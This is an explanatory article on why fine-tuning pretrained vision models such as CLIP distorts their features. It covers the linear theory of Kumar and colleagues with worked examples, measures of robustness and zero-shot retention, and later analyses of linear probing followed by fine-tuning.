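# How fine-tuning distorts the features of pretrained vision models and narrows their zero-shot ability

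## Pretrained vision models, fine-tuning and what is measured

Fine-tuning means taking a neural network already trained on a large, general collection of images and training it further on a smaller collection for one particular job. A hospital might do this with X-rays, or a mapping agency with satellite photographs. People do it because it improves accuracy on that job. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, cite a typical gain, in which pretraining a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network) on unlabelled photographs raises its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small pictures, from 94% to 98%. The fine-tuned network is usually better at its job but often worse, and sometimes much worse, at other things, including things it did well before.

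### Encoder and head

An image classifier of this kind has two parts. The encoder, also called the backbone, turns an image x into a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, the feature vector g(x). The head turns those features into class scores, and it is linear: it holds one weight per feature, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. In symbols, the predictor is

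f(x) = v·g(x)

where v is the head's list of weights. With k classes there are k such lists, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Nearly all of the network sits in the encoder. A head for ten classes on 512 features has 5,120 weights, against tens of millions in the encoder.

The head's output depends only on the encoder's features, so if photographs of rivers and highways had identical features, no choice of v could distinguish them. A head that fits an encoder may no longer fit it after the encoder's weights change.

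The two standard ways to adapt such a model to a new task are linear probing and full fine-tuning. Linear probing freezes the encoder, computes a feature vector for each training image, and fits only the head to these vectors, usually by logistic regression. Full fine-tuning attaches a head and trains it together with the encoder. For each batch of images, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the correct class gets a low probability. It then works out how the loss would change with each weight in the encoder and the head, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The head may start from random numbers or from something better, such as the result of a linear probe. Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning is called LP-FT.

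Full fine-tuning became the default because it is usually more accurate on the task it is trained for. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) compared it with logistic regression on frozen features, using 16 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network was adapted to 12 other datasets with both methods. Fine-tuning did better in 179 of the 192 combinations, generally by more where there was more data. When the training data was cut to between 47 and 800 images in total, the frozen features did as well or better. The test images always came from the same dataset as the training images, so these results don't show how either method affects accuracy on other kinds of images.

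### CLIP and classification without training

Much of the research on that loss uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, because CLIP has many abilities before fine-tuning that it could lose. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query.

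CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same dimension. It is trained without class labels, on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. For each batch, CLIP scales the vectors to length one and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text. This gives a table of about a billion numbers, of which only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The contrastive loss measures how well these similarities identify each image's text among all the texts in the batch, and each text's image among all the images. Lowering the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes the others apart.

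The same machinery can classify images without being fitted to labelled examples. Suppose the image is a satellite photograph of a river, and the possible classes are river, highway and forest. The text encoder turns a caption for each class, such as "a satellite photo of a river", into a vector. These three vectors are the head, and they serve as the weight lists v above. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector too, and the dot product of that vector with each caption's vector is the class score. Say the scores are 0.28 for river, 0.24 for highway and 0.21 for forest, which are invented numbers on a realistic scale. CLIP multiplies the scores by a factor that it learned in pretraining and that Radford and colleagues capped at 100. Multiplying by 100 gives 28, 24 and 21, which convert to probabilities of about 98% for river, just under 2% for highway and 0.1% for forest, even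 though river and highway differ by only 0.04 in cosine similarity.

This is zero-shot classification. Since the head comes from text, its quality depends on the wording. For example, "boxer" is a dog breed in the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset, but the word alone could also mean an athlete, so Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" to the captions. On ImageNet, careful captions and averaging over 80 phrasings raised accuracy by almost 5 percentage points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% there, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that network was trained on.

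CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is above 90% on pictures of pets but poor on satellite images. *GAIA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of captioned satellite images, cites a result in which zero-shot CLIP scores 37.1 points below a supervised ResNet-50 baseline on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images of landscapes in ten classes. Anyone who wants to use CLIP on satellite images therefore has a good reason to fine-tune it.

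### Two different losses

Suppose someone fine-tunes a pretrained vision model on labelled satellite images from North America, and it learns to name land uses there very well. The model can still perform poorly in two separate ways.

The model may do badly on satellite images from another continent, where the classes are the same but roofs, roads and vegetation look different. One of Kumar and colleagues' tests uses the Functional Map of the World dataset, with 62 categories such as "hospital", training images from North America and test images from Africa and Europe. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for this sort of problem, has its own version, in which the test images come from later years than the training images and accuracy can be measured for each region. This version has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. In the experiments of *Accuracy on the Line* (2021),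 accuracy was generally lowest in Africa. The shortage of training images cannot fully explain this, because Oceania had even fewer.

The fine-tuned model may also fail to classify pets. The satellite head has the wrong classes, so testing on pets requires a new head, built from the breed names with CLIP's text encoder and attached to the fine-tuned image encoder. If fine-tuning changed only the image encoder, the text vectors are the same as before, but the image vectors have moved and may no longer align with them.

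These two failures involve different images and different heads, so they need not occur together. Linear probing, for example, doesn't change the encoder, so the model's zero-shot accuracy on pets stays exactly the same, whatever happens to its accuracy on African images. Fine-tuning on North America could also easily improve accuracy on African images while ruining it for pets, because CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on satellite images is low to begin with. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, report that it starts below 30% on the shifted test images of two WILDS datasets, one of them the satellite set. Whether the African result counts as a loss therefore depends on the comparison, since a fine-tuned model can beat the original CLIP on those images and still do worse than a linear probe on the same data.

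### Accuracy under shift

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images drawn in the same way as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share on images of the same classes drawn in a different way. In the satellite case, ID accuracy is measured on new North American images and OOD accuracy on African ones. Wortsman and colleagues instead use the terms "reference distribution" and "shifted distribution". This is reasonable, because a zero-shot model was never trained on the North American images, so they are not strictly in distribution for that model. The usual convention is to define ID and OOD by the fine-tuning data, whichever model is being tested.

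OOD accuracy on its own can mislead, because better models tend to be better everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model with 80% on the standard test and 75% under shift, and another with 90% and 76%. The second is slightly ahead under shift, but it lost 14 points on the way and the first lost only 5. To separate robustness from general quality, they compared 78 ordinary ImageNet models and found that accuracy on the standard test predicts accuracy under shift very well. After a transformation of both axes (the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer) the models lie close to a straight line. Effective robustness is the height of a model above that line:

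ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β(a) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary model with ID accuracy a. If the line predicted 68% for the first model above and 80% for the second (both figures are made up), their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points, respectively.

A method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both tests, so Taori and colleagues also report the plain change in OOD accuracy, which they call relative robustness. Effective robustness, ρ, can also fall while OOD accuracy stays the same. If fine-tuning adds 9 points in distribution and none out of distribution, the line predicts a higher OOD accuracy than before, so ρ drops. A claim that fine-tuning reduces robustness can therefore mean that effective robustness fell or that OOD accuracy fell.

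Most of these measurements use ImageNet as the fine-tuning task and the same handful of shifted test sets. All five contain unaltered images, in contrast to tests that add noise or blur by computer:

- ImageNetV2 is a new test set whose makers reproduced the collection of the original one.
- ImageNet-R has renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet Sketch has sketches in place of photographs.
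- ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's.
- ImageNet-A has natural photographs from 200 classes, all of which a ResNet-50 got wrong.

ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. As a result, models weaker than a ResNet-50 score near chance on it and stronger ones improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the baseline in two pieces.

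### Accuracy on other tasks

The simplest measure of how much zero-shot ability a model keeps is retention, its zero-shot accuracy on another task after fine-tuning as a percentage of its accuracy before. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fully fine-tuned a small CLIP model on 1,600 EuroSAT images, and it reached 97.2% accuracy on EuroSAT. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures of a hundred everyday classes, its zero-shot accuracy fell from 61.3% to about 25%, a retention of 41.2%. Retention was 83.6% on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes.

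Because of that spread, testing only on food would have shown mild forgetting, while testing only on CIFAR-100 would have shown a collapse. The choice of test task can also understate forgetting more systematically. *Don't Forget Why You Started*, a paper on training image-text models on one task after another, warns that tasks close in meaning to the new one can benefit from the training and so create an illusion of retention. A CLIP model tuned on EuroSAT may well improve on a second satellite dataset, but that would be little evidence of how well it still classifies pets.

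Retention also doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of a fall in accuracy. Accuracy on pets may fall because the encoder's features no longer distinguish a beagle from a basset hound, or because the features still distinguish them but no longer align with the text vectors that serve as the head. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore fit a new linear probe on the other task before and after fine-tuning, and call a fall in the probe's accuracy concept forgetting. A new probe can adapt to features that have shifted, provided that a linear head can still separate the classes. Training it requires labelled images of pets, which a zero-shot test needs only for scoring. The probe is also more forgiving than retention, so a model that looks badly damaged when measured by retention can look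 intact when measured with a probe.

### An early warning

The CLIP paper already showed that adapting the model to ImageNet could lower its accuracy on shifted test sets. Radford and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on the features of their best model, which raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they estimated had taken the field about three years. Accuracy also rose on ImageNetV2, but it fell on the other four sets listed above. The smallest drop was 1.9 points, on ImageNet-A, followed by 2.8 on the sketches and 3.8 on ObjectNet, and the largest was 4.7, on the renditions in ImageNet-R. Average accuracy over the seven shifted sets they used fell slightly, and CLIP lost most of its advantage in effective robustness.

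Radford and colleagues trained only a head and kept the encoder frozen, so damage to the features cannot explain the result. Replacing a head made from words with one fitted to ImageNet labels was enough to produce it. They asked whether the same would hold when the whole network is trained, which also changes the encoder and its features, and wrote that they had no confident answer.

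## A linear model in which fine-tuning distorts features

Radford and colleagues left open how training the encoder along with the head would affect accuracy under distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues answered this for a model simple enough to analyse exactly, with a linear encoder and a linear head. Even when the pretrained features are perfect, full fine-tuning leads to wrong predictions on inputs unlike the training data, while linear probing predicts them correctly.

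### The model

An input x is a list of d numbers. The encoder is a table of weights B with k rows and d columns. It turns x into k features, each a weighted sum of the input numbers. With the head v, the prediction is

f(x) = v·Bx

Two linear layers in a row can compute only what a single linear layer can. The prediction equals w·x, where w = Bᵀv has one weight per input number. The split still affects training, because gradient descent on v and B together arrives at a different w from gradient descent on v alone.

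The task is to predict a number y from an input x. The true rule is y = v⋆·B⋆x, where B⋆ is the ideal encoder, v⋆ is the ideal head, and w⋆ denotes their combined weights. The rule is the same in and out of distribution, so one model could be right on both. Pretraining supplies an encoder B₀ close to B⋆. Both encoders are matrices with orthonormal rows, and a rotation of the features doesn't count as an error because the head can undo it. The training loss is the squared error summed over the training examples.

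The training inputs span a subspace S with m dimensions, where m is less than d − k. Kumar and colleagues give the example of 10,000 input dimensions, 5,000 dimensions spanned by the training data, and 100 features. OOD inputs also have components outside S, and the training data don't determine the right weights there. Infinitely many models therefore fit the training data perfectly but differ on inputs outside S. Which one training reaches depends on where it starts and which weights it updates, so the analysis has to follow the whole path of training.

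To make that path tractable, Kumar and colleagues use gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The weights then move continuously:

dv/dt = −2 Σ rᵢ Bxᵢ

dB/dt = −2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Here rᵢ = v·Bxᵢ − yᵢ is the current error on training example i, and v xᵢᵀ is the matrix of products of each head weight with each entry of xᵢ. Full fine-tuning follows both equations, while linear probing follows only the first and keeps B at B₀. Because the steps are infinitely small, nothing that goes wrong in this model can be due to too high a learning rate.

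### What the gradient changes and what it leaves alone

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, Bu keeps its pretrained value however long training lasts. This is because, by the second equation, each training example changes B by a multiple of v xᵢᵀ, which maps u to v(xᵢ·u) = 0. The features of the training inputs do change. An OOD input usually has a part inside S and a part outside it, and fine-tuning changes only the features of the part inside.

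This is feature distortion, and it does harm because fine-tuning rescales or rotates the features in some directions and not in others, while the same head has to work for both. Doubling all the features of all inputs would do no harm, because the head could halve its weights. The output for u can still change, because v changes.

The head and the encoder also cannot move independently. The two equations give

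d(vvᵀ)/dt = −2 Σ rᵢ (Bxᵢvᵀ + v xᵢᵀBᵀ) = d(BBᵀ)/dt

so the difference vvᵀ − BBᵀ never changes. With a single feature this is just v² − ‖B‖², the squared head weight minus the squared length of the encoder's weights. If the head grows, the encoder has to grow with it.

This property is usually called balancedness. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved it for any two consecutive layers with no nonlinear step between them, and for any differentiable loss. They also proved a weaker version for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In those networks, the squared length of the weights entering a neuron minus that of the weights leaving it stays constant. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general law from a symmetry of the loss, as Noether's theorem does for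 conservation laws in physics. The linear model has such a symmetry because multiplying B by a constant and dividing v by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged.

### A worked example with two inputs

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-dimensional drawing. Adding numbers shows how large the effect can be. Each input has two numbers and the model has one feature, so B = (b₁, b₂) and f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂). The true weights are w⋆ = (0.6, 0.8), and all the training inputs lie on the x₁-axis. The correct output is 0.6 for the input (1, 0), which resembles the training data, and 0.8 for the input (0, 1), which doesn't.

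The training data require only that v·b₁ = 0.6. Fine-tuning leaves b₂ alone and keeps v² − b₁² constant. If the head starts at zero, that constant is −p², where p is the pretrained value of b₁. At the end of training, then,

v·b₁ = 0.6 and v² − b₁² = −p²

Substituting v = 0.6/b₁ gives b₁⁴ − p²b₁² − 0.36 = 0, a quadratic equation in b₁². Training converges to a solution of this equation. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) analyzes the same pair of equations and proves that the loss falls exponentially fast if the conserved difference is not zero.

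With perfect features, (0.6, 0.8), linear probing sets v = 1 and predicts correctly everywhere. Fine-tuning instead ends at b₁² = (0.36 + √1.5696)/2 = 0.806, so b₁ = 0.898 and v = 0.668. Because b₁ grows from 0.6 to fit the x-axis, the head v stops growing at about two thirds of its ideal value. The encoder's y-component stays at 0.8, so on the y-axis the model predicts 0.668 × 0.8 = 0.53 instead of 0.8.

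The comparison is less one-sided when the pretrained features are wrong:

| Pretrained (b₁, b₂) | Probed v | Probing on the y-axis (error) | Fine-tuned b₁ and v | Fine-tuning on the y-axis (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), perfect | 1.000 | 0.80 (0) | 0.898 and 0.668 | 0.53 (0.27) |
| (0.8, 0.6), too flat | 0.750 | 0.45 (0.35) | 1.000 and 0.600 | 0.36 (0.44) |
| (0.5, 0.866), too steep | 1.200 | 1.04 (0.24) | 0.859 and 0.698 | 0.60 (0.20) |

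When the features are too flat, probing predicts too little on the y-axis, and fine-tuning predicts even less. When they are too steep, probing predicts too much. Fine-tuning still lowers the prediction, which now offsets some of the error from the features. For this truth and a head started at zero, the two methods are equally accurate when the features are about six degrees too steep. Beyond that, fine-tuning is more accurate, sometimes by a lot. With features (0.1, 0.995), probing needs a head of 6 to fit the x-axis and predicts 5.97 on the y-axis, while fine-tuning predicts 0.77.

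The size of the distortion also depends on how fast the head learns relative to the encoder. *Get rich quick* (2024) gives exact solutions for this one-feature model when the two layers have different learning rates. The conserved quantity is then the encoder's rate times v² minus the head's rate times ‖B‖². If the head's rate is ten times the encoder's, the model fine-tuned from perfect features predicts 0.72 on the y-axis, much closer to 0.8. As the ratio of the head's rate to the encoder's grows, fine-tuning approaches linear probing.

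### The general lower bound

Theorem 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues (3.2 in the conference version) extends the example to any number of inputs and features. At every time t during fine-tuning,

√L_ood ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_max / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w⋆‖) / (1 + ‖w⋆‖)² − ε ]

L_ood is the mean squared error on OOD inputs. Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of OOD input coordinates, and σ_min(Σ) is the mean squared size of the OOD inputs along the direction in which they are smallest. If OOD inputs are small along some direction, errors in that direction add little to L_ood, and the bound shrinks.

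The angle θ_max compares the directions the pretrained encoder responds to with the directions missing from the training data. Each direction the encoder responds to keeps some fraction of its length when projected onto the missing directions, and cos θ_max is the smallest such fraction. In the worked example, cos θ_max is the pretrained b₂. If cos θ_max is zero, some direction the encoder responds to lies entirely within the training data, and the theorem gives no information. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest in the theorem. Fine-tuning would then err in every direction outside the training data, whereas the theorem only establishes errors in some.

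The head alignment error φ measures how badly the head starts:

φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|

where v₀ is the initial head. For a head started at zero, φ equals ‖v⋆‖². A random head is also unlikely to have a small φ, whatever the variance of the random numbers, because it would have to match the ideal head closely along one particular direction.

Finally, ε is the error in the pretrained features, the distance from B₀ to B⋆ after the best rotation. It enters with a minus sign, so worse features give a weaker bound. A plus sign would be wrong because the error in the features and the error from fine-tuning can partly cancel, as they did for the too-steep features in the table. Kumar and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely in general, but their proof doesn't exclude it.

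In the worked example, with OOD inputs spread evenly over both axes, the formula gives 0.20 for perfect features and 0.10 for the too-steep features, while the actual errors are 0.27 and 0.20. For the too-flat features it gives a negative number, which does not constrain the error, even though fine-tuning does worst with those features. The formula's values indicate only a scale, because the proof drops constant factors.

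The bound is weaker still at realistic sizes. With 100 features and a random 5,000-dimensional training subspace of a 10,000-dimensional space, the cosine is about 0.6. If φ and ‖w⋆‖ are both 1, the positive term is about 0.015. The lower bound is then positive only if ε is smaller than about 0.015, while completely unrelated features are √2 apart. The theorem proves that fine-tuning can do harm, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

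### Why the proof works, and why early stopping doesn't help

The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that at some moment during fine-tuning the model is accurate everywhere. Outside the training subspace the features are still the pretrained ones, which are nearly ideal, so accuracy there requires a head close to v⋆. With such a head, accuracy inside the subspace requires the encoder to be nearly ideal there too, at least in the combination of features that v⋆ uses. But balancedness ties the present head and encoder to the initial ones:

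(v·v⋆)² − ‖Bᵀv⋆‖² = (v₀·v⋆)² − ‖B₀ᵀv⋆‖²

If the encoder terms on the two sides are nearly equal, the head terms must be too. The initial head must then have been nearly as well aligned as v⋆, which contradicts a large φ.

In the example with perfect features, the y-axis prediction is right only when the head v equals 1. If v grew from 0 to 1, balancedness would force b₁ up to √1.36 ≈ 1.17, and the model would predict 1.17 on the x-axis instead of 0.6. The model can therefore be right on either axis, but not on both at once.

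The argument doesn't depend on training having finished, so the bound holds at every moment. Early stopping therefore doesn't help here, as it usually does when a model learns something general before it overfits. In all three rows of the table, the fine-tuned head rises steadily from zero and the y-axis prediction rises with it but never reaches 0.8, so stopping early would only make that prediction worse.

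A small φ doesn't guarantee a good result, because its squares hide the sign of the head. If the head in the example starts at −1 with perfect features, φ is zero and the theorem doesn't indicate a problem. But balancedness prevents v from crossing zero, so fine-tuning flips the sign of b₁ instead. The fine-tuned model fits the x-axis with v = −1 and b₁ = −0.6, but predicts −0.8 on the y-axis, where the answer is 0.8.

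### Probing against fine-tuning

Comparing fine-tuning with probing requires an upper bound on probing's error as well as the lower bound on fine-tuning's. Kumar and colleagues prove that the square root of probing's OOD error is at most a constant times ε‖w⋆‖, divided by the squared cosine of the largest angle between the encoder's directions and the training subspace. This cosine is small, and the bound therefore large, when the training data barely activate a feature, as with the features (0.1, 0.995), where probing had to extrapolate from very little.

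Theorem 3.5 combines the two bounds. It assumes that the ID inputs fill a subspace with more dimensions than there are features, that there are enough examples to span it, and that the encoder's ideal directions are neither wholly inside that subspace nor wholly outside it in any respect. As B₀ approaches B⋆, the ratio

L_ood(probing) / L_ood(fine-tuning at any time t)

then goes to zero in probability. Probing's error vanishes as the features improve, while the error of fine-tuning from a random head stays above some positive level. For normally distributed inputs, Kumar and colleagues also derive a threshold on ε below which probing wins. The threshold gets stricter with more features and with less favourable angles.

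In distribution, by contrast, fine-tuning has strictly lower error than probing if the pretrained features cannot express the true rule exactly (Proposition 3.6). This result assumes that fine-tuning converges to a local minimum and that the training data meet a mild condition on angles. Every local minimum of this loss is also a global one, so fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly, and with enough examples it is correct on the whole ID subspace. Probing can adjust only k numbers, so it generally cannot fit the true rule on a subspace of more than k dimensions. The two-input example has just one training dimension and one feature, so both methods fit the training data and fine-tuning has no advantage in distribution.

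The same theory applies when there is no shift but very little data. Kumar and colleagues point out in their slides that a few training examples don't span many of the directions, so new inputs from the same source fall partly outside the span. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues found that frozen features did as well as fine-tuning, or better, when there were few images.

### Starting from a probed head

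If fine-tuning distorts features because the head starts far from the ideal one, starting with a better head should reduce the distortion. This is the theoretical case for LP-FT, which trains the head by linear probing before fine-tuning the whole model. Proposition 3.7 confirms it when the pretrained features are perfect. Linear probing then finds the ideal head, so every training error is zero and the gradients for both v and B are zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes nothing and the OOD error stays at zero, whereas fine-tuning from a random head has a positive OOD error at all times.

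This is a weak result, since probing alone would have done equally well. Kumar and colleagues call it a "first cut", and it leaves open what LP-FT does with imperfect features. Adding a third input shows that it can help or hurt. Let the true weights be (0.6, 0, 0.8), and let the training inputs spread equally along the first two axes, so that the third axis is out of distribution. There is still one feature, and v² minus the squared length of B still stays constant.

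Suppose first that the pretrained features are (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). Probing gives v = 0.8. In distribution, it predicts 0.38 instead of 0.6 on the first axis and 0.29 instead of 0 on the second. Out of distribution, on the third axis, it predicts 0.64 instead of 0.8. Fine-tuning from a zero head and LP-FT both fit the first two axes perfectly. On the third, fine-tuning predicts only 0.53, while LP-FT ends with v = 0.87 and predicts 0.70. LP-FT is therefore the most accurate of the three out of distribution and ties with fine-tuning in distribution.

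With features (0.4, 0.3, 0.866), probing predicts 0.83 on the third axis, which is 0.03 too high. The fine-tuning stage of LP-FT raises the prediction to 0.88, more than doubling the OOD error to 0.08, so stopping that stage early would help here. Fine-tuning from zero has a larger error than either, at 0.20. In this small model, the second stage of LP-FT always ends with a larger head if probing left any training error. A larger head helps when probing's predictions off the training data are too low and hurts when they are too high.

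Kumar and colleagues could not prove a general guarantee for LP-FT. Balancedness let them prove a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. They also knew of no formula for the training path except in very special cases. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) has since given explicit solutions for two-layer linear networks under a broad range of "λ-balanced" starting conditions, and applies them to topics including transfer learning.

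Later papers sometimes overstate what the theory proves. *Learning to Generalize for Cross-domain QA* (2023) cites it as proof that a probed head can lower OOD error more than a random one, and extends the argument to language models. Theorem 3.3 gives a smaller lower bound on the error for a better head, which allows a smaller error but doesn't guarantee one. Only Proposition 3.7 proves that the error is lower, and it applies only to perfect features.

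### From the linear model to image classifiers

The two results the theory is built on hold for any differentiable loss. The gradient for B is still a sum of multiples of v xᵢᵀ, so features outside the training span stay fixed, and balancedness holds too. The bound doesn't carry over to classification, because it concerns errors in a predicted number, and a large error of that kind can mean only a modest loss of accuracy. The model fine-tuned from perfect features predicted 0.53 instead of 0.8 on the y-axis, a third too low, but a classifier that uses only the sign would have been right. The model's overall weights, (0.6, 0.53), are about 11 degrees off the true direction, so that classifier would misclassify about 6% of inputs spread evenly in all directions.

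The larger gap between the theory and real networks is that the theory assumes a linear model. It requires directions that the training data don't span, and for raw pixels there may be none, because ImageNet has 1.28 million training images and a standard 224 × 224 colour image has only 150,528 numbers. Kumar and colleagues suggest instead approximating a network as a linear model with one input dimension per weight. A large network has far more weights than training images, so the data leave many of these directions unspanned. Kumar and colleagues left extending their theorems to this case for future work.

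In a deep network, the features of OOD images do change, because all images pass through the same weights. They should still change less than the features of ID images, and the experiments in the same paper mostly support this weaker prediction. Weight decay, a common addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, invalidates the exact result even in the linear model, because it also shrinks the features that the training data don't affect.

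Researchers have begun to analyze nonlinear models as well. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) argues that LP-FT still distorts features in its second stage, and instead studies training in which the encoder learns more slowly throughout.

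## Later theory on when fine-tuning keeps or damages features

In the linear model, the second stage of LP-FT is harmless when the pretrained features are perfect. On a real task, probing nearly always leaves some training error, so the second stage moves the features. Later papers analyse how far the features move, whether that does harm, and what matters besides the starting head. Each paper uses its own simplified model, and only some include experiments on real vision networks.

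### How far the features move

When a network's weights change only slightly, its output changes almost in proportion. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) uses this approximation, comparing the gradients of the output at two inputs to measure how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. Tomihari and Sato (2024) applied it to LP-FT in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, treating all of fine-tuning as a single step of gradient descent on all the training data.

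Let V be the head, with one row of weights per class. Let δᵢ be the error on training example i, which is the correct label (a vector with a single 1) minus the predicted probabilities. With learning rate η, the features and class scores of any input x change by

change in g(x) = η Σ K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ

change in f(x) = η Σ [(g(x)·g(xᵢ) + 1) I + V K(x, xᵢ) Vᵀ] δᵢ

Here K is the kernel of the encoder alone and I is the identity matrix. The first term in the square brackets comes from updating the head, and the second from updating the encoder. For a linear encoder, K(x, xᵢ) is (x·xᵢ)I. It is zero when x is orthogonal to every training input, which gives Kumar and colleagues' result that the features of such inputs stay fixed.

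Probing reduces the movement by making the errors δᵢ smaller. Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, had already derived a similar rough bound, in which the average movement of the features is at most a constant times the average size of δᵢ when fine-tuning starts. They also noted that this size is practically never zero, since even a classifier that picks the right class gives it a probability below 100%.

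Tomihari and Sato add the size of the head, V, to the analysis. V appears once in the formula for the change in the features and twice in the encoder's contribution to the scores, so a head ten times as large moves the features ten times as far but increases the encoder's contribution a hundredfold. A given change in the scores therefore requires about a tenth as much feature movement. Heads trained by linear probing tend to be large because they are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. Once a head classifies most training examples correctly, enlarging it makes the predictions more confident and lowers this loss further. The squared loss in the linear model has no such effect.

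In one experiment, Tomihari and Sato trained RoBERTa, a language model, to classify 3,000 Amazon reviews by sentiment. Probing increased the norm of the head from 0.95 to 120, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 0.95. LP-FT then moved the features 7 to 10 times less than full fine-tuning on Amazon reviews and three other sentiment datasets. However, LP-FT also used a learning rate ten times lower on this task, which would reduce the movement by itself. In a cleaner test, they multiplied the starting head by factors from 0.1 to 100. Larger heads almost always led to less movement, even when the head was random.

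Moving the features less made little difference to accuracy. LP-FT scored 88.9% on Amazon reviews and full fine-tuning scored 88.7%. Of the other three datasets, LP-FT was ahead by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two and behind by 0.2 on the third, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Linear probing, which doesn't move the features at all, did worse than both methods on all four datasets. The linear theory predicts that probing beats fine-tuning out of distribution only if the pretrained features are good enough, and in these tests they apparently weren't. Tomihari and Sato tested only language models.

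Ren and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 to STL10, a ten-class set of photographs. They trained the head for varying numbers of epochs before fine-tuning the whole network. Validation accuracy was highest when the head was partly trained, rather than untrained or fully trained. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a geometric explanation for this. If the features barely move, the clusters of different classes still overlap, and if they move too much, they lose information learned in pretraining.

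This goes against the simplest reading of the linear theory, in which the head should be as good as possible before the encoder starts to change. But the validation images came from the same dataset as the training images, so stopping the probe early might still reduce OOD accuracy. Repeating the experiment with a shifted test set would show whether it does.

### A feature that pretraining missed

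The kernel approximation holds the gradients at their starting values, so it cannot describe an encoder that learns a genuinely new feature. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion analyse that case. Their network has one hidden layer:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘ₊₁σ(wₘ₊₁·x)

Here σ is the ReLU function. Each hidden unit computes one feature, which depends on the direction of its weights wᵢ, and the aᵢ are the head weights. The true rule has the same form, with m + 1 features, all with head weight 1. Pretraining has found m of the true directions exactly. The last unit has tiny weights that point in a random direction, and fine-tuning has to turn them towards the missing feature. The inputs are normally distributed, and the true directions are perpendicular to each other.

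Perpendicular features are still correlated here, because σ never gives a negative value. Linear probing therefore gives the old features too much weight, to make up for the missing one. If the old features do this alone, the formulas in the proof put the best weight for each at

1 + 1/(π + m − 1)

With 20 old features, probing sets each of their head weights to 1.045 instead of 1. The old features still reproduce only about 29% of the missing feature's mean square, so substantial errors remain. In the second stage of LP-FT, these head weights have to return to 1 while the last unit learns. All the weights train at the same rate, so the remaining errors also move the old units, which were already right. Boursier and Flammarion conclude that LP-FT delays distortion but doesn't prevent it.

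This is consistent with the linear result that LP-FT is harmless with perfect features, because "perfect" there means that the encoder has everything the task needs, so probing leaves no error. In the ReLU model, each old feature is perfect but the set is incomplete. In both models, fine-tuning leaves the features unchanged if probing removes all the training error, and otherwise it generally changes them.

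Boursier and Flammarion's remedy is to train the head much faster than the encoder. In the limit where the head learns infinitely faster, it is always the best head for the current features. Each wᵢ then keeps its length and can only turn, at a speed proportional to 1/‖wᵢ‖². A unit a thousandth as long as the others turns about a million times faster for the same gradient, so it can turn to the missing direction before the old units have moved noticeably. In the linear model, balancedness also keeps ‖B‖² constant in this limit.

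By the main theorem, with high probability, the new unit converges to the missing direction exponentially fast after an initial delay. This requires a number of training examples that is proportional to the input dimension d and doesn't grow with m, while learning all the features from scratch would take on the order of m·d examples. The theorem also requires d to be at least of order m², because otherwise the new unit may start where training leads it to a wrong direction.

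The guarantee holds in the limit where the head trains infinitely fast and the new unit is vanishingly small. It also requires pretraining to have left such a unit. Boursier and Flammarion argue this is realistic because large networks have more units than they need and weight decay shrinks the unused ones.

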